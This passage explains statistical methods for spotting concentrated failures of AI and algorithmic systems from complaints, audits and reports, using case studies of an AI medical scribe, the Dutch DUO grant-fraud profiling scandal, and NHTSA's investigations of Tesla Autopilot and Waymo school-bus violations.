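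Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β. If an alarm comes quickly, the analyst can repeat the test on the same data with higher values to see how large the excess is. Their method allows this without a further correction.

The groups that the betting test flagged first experienced more harm, with an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on the setting. These values are higher than the mathematics guarantees. In the third reporting pattern, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per incident as the average, so an alarm at β = 1.8 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.8/2.7 = 0.67. The test probably worked because the groups that lenders rejected most often overall were also the ones they rejected most often despite healthy finances. This overlap may not exist in other systems.

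The third pattern also produced the quickest alarms, although its complaints were the least closely connected to harm. A fast alarm therefore does not necessarily indicate a serious problem. A high relative risk also does not prove discrimination, because lenders consider more than the debt-to-income ratio.

Real complaints would also arrive more slowly than simulated ones. If only 1% of rejected applicants complained, collecting 519 reports would take about 52,000 rejections.

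### What analysts have to know in advance

The test requires the share of users in each group. Even for vaccines, the researchers had to estimate these shares, because government data broke down the vaccinated population by age and by sex but not by both together. They multiplied the age share by the sex share. If 16% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 47% were male, the estimate for young men would be 7.5%. But if young men were less willing to be vaccinated than young women, their true share would be lower, and the test would underestimate their excess of reports.

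The shares can also change as reports come in. Suppose Portuguese speakers grow from 5% to 15% of a chatbot's users and file 15% of the complaints. If the analyst still uses the old figure with β = 2, the cut-off is 10%, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm. A developer can avoid this by updating the shares from its own logs, but researchers who search public posts, as some have done with Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, don't know how many people used the system without posting about it.

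The test can only examine groups that the reports identify. The vaccine reports did not include race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not test for differences between ethnic groups. Groups can also be based on technical details. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping reports by medicine batch to find manufacturing faults, and an AI developer could group them by software version or the language of the request. A complaint form can record such details automatically, whereas the reporter usually has to supply personal ones.

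Unequal reporting is harder to correct, because the complaints don't show how many incidents went unreported. An organisation can estimate this by checking a random sample of uses from each group and counting how many of the failures led to a complaint. The more the groups' reporting rates differ, the higher β has to be and the longer the test takes.

### When one doctor writes a third of the comments

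Complaints about a real medical AI system show how uneven reporting can be. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments on a scribe that a large US hospital system had used in 50,123 consultations between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors could comment on each note in the app, but they left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 consultations.

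Only 55 of the 470 doctors left comments, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total. The researchers used software to sort the comments by topic, removed 77 that did not concern safety, and sorted the remaining 390 again. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, was about medication errors such as wrong names and doses. The second largest, with 67, was about sleep medicine, including missing symptoms and phone numbers for sleep centres.

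The sleep cluster seems to come mainly from one sleep specialist who commented often, although it resembles a correlated rare failure, in which a scribe that works well elsewhere struggles with one specialty. The researchers concluded that the scribe had made these mistakes, but they did not conclude that it was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

Repeated reports from one person can also distort the betting test, which counts each report as separate evidence. In the earlier example, each report from the group added 0.59 and the alarm went off at 5.67, so ten in a row would set it off even if one person wrote them all.

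To reduce the influence of frequent commenters, the researchers kept at most ten comments from each doctor. This affected five doctors, but a cluster of 13 comments about sleep remained. That may partly be because they kept each doctor's ten most typical comments, which for a sleep specialist would mostly concern sleep. Still, the 13 comments must have come from at least two doctors, so the specialist was probably not the only one to notice the problem.

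Counting each reporter once is the safest way to prevent one person from causing an alarm, but it can hide real failures. A sleep specialist's 60 comments may describe 60 separate mistakes, each with a different patient, and few other doctors may be in a position to notice them. An analyst therefore needs to know both the number of comments and the number of doctors who made them. Sixty comments from 30 doctors suggest a widespread fault, while 60 from one doctor could mean that the scribe fails in a particular kind of consultation, that the doctor uses it in an unusual way, or that the doctor comments more than others. Reading a sample of notes from other doctors' sleep consultations would help distinguish these explanations.

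The silence of the other 415 doctors is also hard to interpret, because a doctor may correct a note without telling anyone. The hospital system's survey reached more people, but only 50 of the 279 doctors who responded used the scribe that the comments were about. Some praised the accuracy of the notes, while others described invented diagnoses and examination findings. A record of doctors' edits to the notes would provide evidence about those who never comment, but it would miss mistakes they overlooked.

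### The failure rate depends on the reviewer's instructions

Checking every note avoids the problem of missing complaints, but someone has to decide what counts as a failure. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some invented. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible mistakes. Two models then tried to refute each important one, and a third decided when they disagreed.

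At least one mistake remained in 31.3% of the notes. One note listed half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified. Others described physical examinations even though the consultations were by telephone. The scribes had no access to patient records and sometimes invented a patient's name or sex, which probably inflated the rate. Without invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

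If 31.3% of the scribe's notes in the hospital study had contained a mistake, that would be about 15,700 notes, or about 40 for every safety-related comment. The products and consultations differed, so this is only a rough indication of how many mistakes can go unreported.

The researchers then compared ways of reviewing the 1,295 possible mistakes in 115 of the notes. The strict instruction was to reject a possible mistake if there was any defensible reason to, while the lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct.

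| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible mistakes upheld | Notes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a tiebreak | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes with a failure therefore ranged from 28% to 97% for the same notes. Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing the models' decisions. One confirmed 20 of the 21 mistakes that the models had upheld, and the other confirmed all 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected mistakes they saw to be genuine, which suggests that the strict standard misses real failures. This evidence is limited because clinicians may tend to accept any mistake they are asked to check.

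If a hospital changed its review instructions halfway through the year, its failure rate could triple even if the scribe stayed the same. Using the same instructions throughout makes comparisons fairer, but the choice of instructions still affects how products compare. Under the strict instruction, reviewers upheld a share of possible mistakes about 4.5 times as high for one product as for another. Under the lenient one, the largest ratio between products was 1.2, and two products swapped ranks.

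A very lenient standard also makes a vulnerable subgroup hard to find. If 96.5% of all notes contain a failure, no group's rate can be more than 1.04 times the average, compared with 3.6 times if 27.8% do. An analyst who prefers the lenient standard can count serious mistakes separately or compare the number of mistakes per note.

Automated reviews can count the same error repeatedly, just as a doctor who comments often can be counted repeatedly. By one estimate, the 618 mistakes that Fox and colleagues counted across all the notes were about 265 separate errors, because several searches had found the same ones. Eleven, all from one consultation, concerned a thumb splint that the notes recorded as fitted, although the doctor had suggested it and immediately withdrawn the suggestion. The number of affected consultations is therefore as important for an audit as the number of reporters is for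 complaints.

### Pooling tasks that use the same ability

Even with consistent reviews, a hospital that monitors each AI tool separately may find too few failures in each to see a pattern. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they rely on, such as summarising or translating. This makes sense when several tools use the same underlying model, because a weakness in that model can affect them all.

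In a hypothetical example, one hospital uses AI to summarise hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves out information, but not often enough to cause concern. When the hospital pools the failures, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three tools.

Pooling reports from several tools can reveal an increase that is too small to stand out in any one of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that three tools each normally leave out important information twice a month, and the count rises to five for each. At the normal rate, a single tool has about a 5% chance of five or more failures in a month, which would hardly justify an investigation. For the three together, the expected count is 6, and the chance of 15 or more is about 0.14%.

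Pooling can hide a fault that affects only one tool, as it can with successive versions of one product, so the hospital also has to test each tool separately. It also needs to record the length of each input, the feature that the failures share. Without that record, the hospital could tell from the pooled count that something was wrong with the summaries, but not what triggered it.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge several practical problems. There is no complete list of abilities to monitor, and some tasks use more than one. Staff may write their own prompts without telling the hospital, so those uses aren't counted. Suppliers may update a model without notice. People can't review everything, so under the proposal AI models check first and people review the cases the models flag. The hospital would have to keep the instructions for those models fixed, because in the scribe audit, changing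 the instructions could alter the result more than changing the model.

The researchers also suggest that hospitals using the same models could monitor them together, which would help detect faults too rare for one hospital to find. The hospitals could do this without sharing patient data, but they would need to record their use of AI in a common format.

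## Dutch student-grant checks: a shared background the agency did not record

A common format for pooled records helps only if it has a field for the feature the failures share. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students were wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. Most of the students it checked in 2014 and 2019 had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. DUO did not record students' backgrounds, so it could not have found this pattern in its own data.

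### How DUO chose whom to check

DUO gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education. Students generally got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The adjustment of up to 30 points depended on discrepancies in the student's recorded age and on how long the student had lived away from home.

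Without an adjustment, an 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived within a kilometre of their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 22-year-old university student who lived more than 50 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

Staff then worked through the list by hand, starting with the highest scores. They checked students' social media and who else lived at the address, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). They skipped some groups, including couples and residents of student houses. Inspectors visited the remaining students, and DUO could demand repayment and impose a fine if it concluded that a student was really living at home.

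### How the pattern came to light

Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers and a student had warned DUO about possible ethnic profiling, although the agency had said it never received such warnings. In June 2023 the news programme NOS op 3 and the investigative platform Investico published a survey of lawyers. Of the students whose cases had reached court, 97% had a migration background. The education minister called this finding very worrying in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023).

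In 2014, only 28% of all grant recipients had a migration background, so the 97% share among court cases was a strong signal. But it could not show where the problem arose, because that share also depends on which students object to a decision and find a lawyer.

DUO handled objections on paper, so anyone looking for patterns had to read the files. After the news reports, staff went through eleven years of objections and appeals and found two that raised concerns about profiling. This account comes from *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a review the education ministry commissioned from the consulting firm PwC.

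PwC also found that some officials had known about the pattern before the checks officially began. A document from February 2010 noted that the process selected mainly vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. The government left this out of its progress reports to parliament. When the minister asked about selection methods in 2022, DUO replied that it saw no sign of criteria based on nationality. Nationality was indeed not among the inputs, but nobody had measured the outcomes of the selection.

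### What two audits found

PwC had no data on students' backgrounds either, so it instead used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It then applied the 80% rule, a US test for biased selection. The rule divides the majority's chance of selection by the minority's, and treats a result below 80% as disproportionate. The manual selection failed this test, while the risk score failed it only in some years. PwC also found that 69% of the students selected for further investigation had not misused the grant. That share stayed fairly constant, but DUO did not change its method.

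Neighbourhood data can make a difference between people look much smaller than it is. Suppose inspectors visit students in one group six times as often as other students, and the group makes up 50% of students in one neighbourhood and 15% in another. If the rate for other students is 1, the average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 in the first neighbourhood and 0.15 × 6 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.75 in the second. The first neighbourhood's average is therefore only twice the second's.

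Better data arrived in May 2024, when Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It gave the results as group totals to DUO and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that DUO had asked to examine the checks. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports these figures for 2014:

| Group of students | Number | Share with a non-European background |
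|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Cleared by the check | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Judged to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

DUO therefore selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background, compared with about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. The first group was 6.2 times as likely to be checked, but only twice as likely to have a high score.

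The manual selection accounts for much of the gap. If staff had picked students at random within the high, low and unknown risk groups, about 32% of those selected would have had a non-European background, instead of 63%. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that the working instructions could have raised the share. For example, staff skipped student houses, where few students with a migration background live, according to PwC.

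An audit of the score alone could have missed the problem. In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to have a high score, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected. Many students who had migrated themselves had parents with no known address, which gave the students a score of zero. These zeros offset the high scores of students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents.

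DUO concluded that about 60% of the checked students with a non-European background had misused the grant, compared with 16% of the others. This could reflect a real difference in misuse, a difference in how staff chose whom to check, or harsher judgements during visits. Algorithm Audit could not tell which, partly because DUO's random sample of students was too small. But students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

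With data on students' backgrounds, DUO could have noticed the imbalance almost immediately. At the 2014 rate, 20 checks would include about 13 students with a non-European background, compared with an expected 4.4. The probability of 13 or more by chance is about 0.00004.

### Apologies and repayments

DUO switched to random checks in 2023. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. European law allows such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria and concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was unlawful, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable.

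In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every penalty that resulted from the risk-based checks since 2012. LINDA.'s *DUO begint met compensatie voor discriminatie rond studiebeurzen* reports a budget of €61 million and more than 10,000 eligible students. Repayments began in September 2025.

The minister accepted in April 2026 that the state was also liable for damages. *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) describes an offer of €500 to about 12,000 people who received an inspection visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who received a penalty. Up to 4,000 people from earlier trials of the method can also apply. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant, because the government treats all the evidence from these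 checks as unlawfully obtained.

### Sorting students into clusters

The linked data could settle the question because journalists had already named the group to look for. The earlier test on vaccine and mortgage data also relied on groups that analysts had defined in advance. Unsupervised bias detection looks for groups that nobody has defined. Holstege and colleagues tried it on DUO's 2014 data, leaving out 34,050 students with an unknown risk. Their tool works as follows:

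1. Set aside 20% of the students for testing.
2. Treat the rest as one cluster, and split it into two groups with similar education, age and distance from parents.
3. Choose the cluster with the most even mix of high-risk and other students, and split that one in the same way.
4. Continue until any further split would produce a cluster below a minimum size.
5. Assign each student in the test set to the most similar cluster, and compare the high-risk share inside each cluster with the share outside it.

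The separate test set serves the same purpose as the second half of the population in the star-sign study. In simulations with no real differences between groups, the clusters seemed to differ on the data used to form them, but not on new data. The researchers also corrected for testing several clusters.

The tool found three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
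|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

In the test set, 49% of students in the third cluster had a high score, compared with 14% of the other students. The test was almost bound to find a difference, because DUO had calculated the score mainly from education, age and distance, and the tool sorted students by the same three features. The clusters would have had different scores even if the score had treated every ethnic group equally.

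Visits that found nothing wrong would have been a more informative outcome to analyse, because that outcome did not follow automatically from the three features. But DUO had manual review results for only 3,179 students, too few to form even one cluster at the smallest minimum size the researchers tried, which was 5,000.

The tool did not use data on migration background. The researchers estimated those percentages afterwards. Statistics Netherlands had supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each of the 160 possible combinations of the three features. Every student with the same combination belongs to the same cluster, so the researchers could calculate a weighted average for each cluster.

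The third cluster is a poor substitute for the group that was treated unfairly. Most of its members did not have a non-European background, and it contained only about a third of the students who did. About half of those students were in the second cluster, where the share of high-risk students was close to the average.

### Scanning for the largest excess

Clusters of several thousand people can hide a much smaller group with a high failure rate. Subset scanning instead searches combinations of feature values for the group whose outcomes differ most from a model's predictions. Zhang and Neill (2016) call their version Bias Scan in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*.

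A group can include several values of each feature, such as students at either vocational level, aged 15 to 20, who live within two kilometres of their parents. DUO's data had four types of education, five age bands and eight known distance bands, which allow (2⁴ − 1) × (2⁵ − 1) × (2⁸ − 1) = 118,575 such groups. Bias Scan gives each group a score:

score = ln(*q*) × number of failures − Σ ln(1 − *p* + *q* × *p*),

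where *p* is each person's predicted probability of failure, and *q* is the factor by which the actual odds in the group exceed the predicted ones. The method uses the value of *q* that makes the score as high as possible.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% failure rate for a group of 100 people, and 20 of them experience a failure. The predicted odds are 1 to 9 and the actual odds are 1 to 4, so *q* is 2.25 and the score is 4.4. A group of 1,000 with the same rates would score 44, because the same excess is stronger evidence in a larger group.

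The scan avoids scoring every group by taking one feature at a time and finding the set of values that gives the highest score while the other features stay fixed. It repeats this for each feature until the score stops rising. This can miss the highest-scoring group, so a later version, described in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), repeats the search from random starting points.

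To judge whether the highest score could be due to chance, the analyst simulates many datasets in which the model's predictions are correct and runs the whole search on each. The real score has to exceed nearly all of the highest scores from the simulated datasets. Because the whole search is repeated each time, the analyst doesn't need a separate correction for the number of groups searched.

Zhang and Neill compared the scan with lasso regression, a standard method that looks for individual combinations of features with unusual outcomes. When they spread an artificial bias across several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and lasso about 25%. Lasso did better when the bias was concentrated in a single combination of two or three values.

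They also tested COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, on 6,172 people. It underestimated the risk for those with more than five previous offences, of whom 72% reoffended against a predicted 60%. After the researchers corrected for previous offences, the scan detected predictions that were too low for men under 25 and too high for a group of 202 women charged with minor offences, of whom 21% reoffended against a predicted 38%.

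The women's group included only those with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason why the model would be wrong for those scores but right for the ones in between, so the search may have fitted some noise. When Zhang and Neill repeated their analyses of several datasets using only half the data, the groups they found were biased in the same direction in the other half, but less strongly.

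### From a proxy to an explanation

Such tools can find groups that nobody thought to examine, as their developers sometimes say, but only groups defined by combinations of recorded features. Neither method can identify a feature that is missing from the data. At best, they find a proxy, a recorded feature correlated with the missing one, and they find nothing if no proxy exists.

Two of the features DUO used, education level and distance from parents, were strong proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest vocational level had such a background, compared with 13% of university students. The share was about four times as high among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents as among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these effects, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and DUO gave older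 students fewer points.

Someone still had to recognise what vocational education and living a short distance from home had in common. PwC could explain part of the connection because earlier research had shown that children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to move less far from home. Analysts needed linked data to confirm the explanation, just as the carbamazepine researchers needed blood samples.

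A proxy can be linked to failures for several reasons. If a voice assistant fails most often on old phones in one region, the cause might be the local accent, poor microphones or slow connections. A developer has to find the cause before fixing the problem, because better training data for the accent won't help if the microphones are causing the failures.

### Linking records without collecting ethnicity

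The obvious remedy is to record students' ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the collection of this data, with good reason, because an agency that stores it could leak it or use it to choose whom to check. DUO would have been a risky place to keep it. PwC cites a government audit that found the agency had not deleted or anonymised any personal data from these checks since 2011.

The EU's AI Act allows the use of such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers are still unsure how this exception fits with privacy law.

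A statistics office can avoid much of the problem by linking the records itself. Statistics Netherlands already knew where students and their parents were born, so DUO did not have to ask them. The office combined its records with DUO's and released totals for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit could then compare selection rates without learning any individual's background.

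Analysts who receive only totals have to decide in advance which groups they want, so they can't follow up an unexpected result without asking for more data. They also can't see differences within broad categories such as "non-European". One solution is to run the search inside the statistics office and release only the results.

Most AI developers would find linkage harder than DUO did. They may have users in many countries, and an email address is usually not enough to find someone in a population register. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users about themselves and have an independent organisation link the answers to the failure records. But users who answer may differ from those who don't.

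Releasing only totals also works less well when failures are rare. Statistics Netherlands does not publish results for groups of fewer than ten people. The faulty subgroup in the first worked example produced five failures a month, so even if each affected a different person, the office would usually need at least two months of data before it could release a count. Because of rounding, a published count of 10 could mean any number from 10 to 14. That would still reveal a tenfold excess but could hide a small one.

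## Driver assistance and robotaxis: crashes and violations with a common trigger

The Dutch students shared a background, whereas failures of automated driving more often share a trigger, such as a particular kind of road scene. The people harmed may have nothing else in common. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has investigated Teslas on Autopilot that hit emergency vehicles parked at accident scenes, and Waymo driverless taxis that illegally passed stopped school buses.

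### Eleven crashes at emergency scenes

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), most happened after dark, at scenes with warnings such as flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Every Tesla had Autopilot or its cruise control on as it approached the scene.

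With about 765,000 of these cars on the road, that was one crash for every 70,000 cars in three and a half years. The crashes happened in 11 different places in nine states, so a local police force would have seen only one.

Anyone reviewing one of these crashes alone could also reasonably have blamed the driver for not paying attention. By June 2022 NHTSA had added six crashes to the list and removed one, for a total of 16. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that all 16 happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed records from 11 of the crashes show that no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

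When the files were read together, most of the drivers seemed to have satisfied the car's checks without watching the road. All 11 had their hands on the wheel, which the car treated as a sign of attention. Nine of the cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all. NHTSA argued that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

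### A wider problem than emergency vehicles

NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
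| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 |

Fourteen people died in the first group of crashes, which includes those at emergency scenes and one in North Carolina in which a Tesla at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more.

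The crashes into emergency vehicles had led investigators to a more general fault in Autopilot, which did too little to keep drivers attentive. By October 2021 Tesla had released software updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark. Such an update could not have helped the driver in Virginia who hit a tractor-trailer turning across a highway in 2023.

NHTSA also asked twelve other manufacturers about their driver-assistance systems. It compared designs and crash circumstances because the number of reports alone would have been misleading. Autopilot was an outlier in combining extensive control of the car with weak checks on the driver. It also switched off automatic steering when the driver adjusted the wheel, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically. This comparison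 helps explain why Tesla drivers might stop paying attention, but it doesn't measure how much more often they crashed.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update meant to make the warnings more effective. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only installation. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a separate review of whether the update works (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024), partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Another reason was that owners had to opt in to parts of the remedy and could reverse them, according to the news article *Tesla autopilot nhtsa investigation recall software fix*. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

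### How Austin's school buses counted Waymo's violations

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on a single media report of the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

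Waymos had also passed school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. The school district already had cameras on its buses to film illegal passing, and after the Atlanta incident it searched the footage for Waymos and found them. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police official who said that no bus driver had reported a Waymo.

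By November 20, Austin ISD had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo did not pause its service.

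The cameras could count violations nobody had noticed, but were not designed to count vehicles that stopped correctly. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the missing exposure count, the number of times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

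Waymo found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such incidents. It installed a fix between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

In its letter, the Austin school district complained of five more violations after November 5, when Waymo had assured it that an update was in place. But Waymo was still installing the update, so some of the cars involved may not have had it. By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, although Education Week (2026) reports 23.

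That was at most five more violations in roughly five school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected 7.5 and had about a 24% chance of seeing five or fewer. It could not tell from this count whether the fix had helped.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On January 12, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Changing how the car weighs blocking a bus does not correct a remote worker's wrong answer, so the same kind of violation can continue after the original fault is fixed.

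On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix could still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If Waymos passed three buses a week for nine weeks before the fix and one a week for 35 school weeks afterwards, 35 of the 62 incidents would come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by two thirds. Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

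Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March. If violations had continued at even one a school week, there would have been about 20 between April and early November. The lack of citations would be good evidence of improvement, provided that the cars still met as many buses and the authorities kept issuing citations. But violations can go uncited, as happened with the first incident that Waymo later traced to the software fault.

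### Crashes compared with camera footage

The Autopilot investigation began with 11 crashes over three and a half years. Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations in about three months, and nobody was hurt. Like near misses in aviation, the violations were frequent enough to reveal a problem before a serious accident did.

That advantage depended on equipment the district had already installed for another purpose. Emergency scenes have no equivalent.

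The cameras also covered only one trigger, so they could not have revealed a problem at railway crossings, for example. A city without such cameras might not have learned about the school-bus incidents. A manufacturer's own logs can cover every trigger, but someone has to look for each one. Waymo's monitoring detected the rise in school-bus incidents, and its engineers needed the software records to explain it.

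### What companies have to report

Since June 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report a driver-assistance crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. The requirements for driverless vehicles also cover less serious crashes.

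NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. A driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed, and a minor driverless crash has to be reported only if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told the regulator that day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026).

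Such changes make trends harder to follow. If 30 of every 100 reports had qualified only because a vehicle was towed, the count would fall by 30% after the amendment even if the roads were no safer. The order also covers only crashes, so Waymo does not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

### Why the reports can't give crash rates

The order does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate. Total mileage would not be enough to compare fleets, because some roads are more dangerous than others. Suppose a system has 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 in cities. A fleet that does 90% of its driving on highways would average 0.28, and one that does half would average 0.6. The second fleet would look more than twice as dangerous, although both use the same system. For a narrow trigger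 such as an emergency scene, investigators would need to know how many times cars passed one with the system on.

Manufacturers also differ in how many crashes they learn about. A car with a mobile connection can report a crash automatically, while other manufacturers may have to wait for a customer to make a claim. The following numbers are invented:

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
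| Miles driven in the same conditions | 100 million | 100 million |
| Actual crashes | 50 | 100 |
| Share the manufacturer learns about | 80% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 40 | 20 |

Manufacturer A's system is twice as safe, but A reports twice as many crashes. A regulator that ranked manufacturers by number of reported crashes would investigate the wrong one first and give the others a reason not to improve their monitoring.

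Tesla resembles manufacturer A in this respect, because most of the other companies NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. But Tesla does not learn about every crash. Its cars need a signal and an undamaged antenna to report one, and they largely report only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's telemetry did not fully account for the difference in crash reports between Tesla and the other manufacturers, but it could not calculate Autopilot's true crash rate.

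### How a good average can hide a concentrated failure

Tesla and Waymo both argue that their systems are safer overall than human drivers. Tesla publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than the US average. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo also said that its updated software was better than human drivers around school buses.

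Such comparisons have to count the same kinds of crashes on the same kinds of roads. Tesla's published rates usually count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. If an analyst compared these rates with the human rate for all police-reported crashes, a system no safer than a human would look more than five times as safe. Drivers also tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

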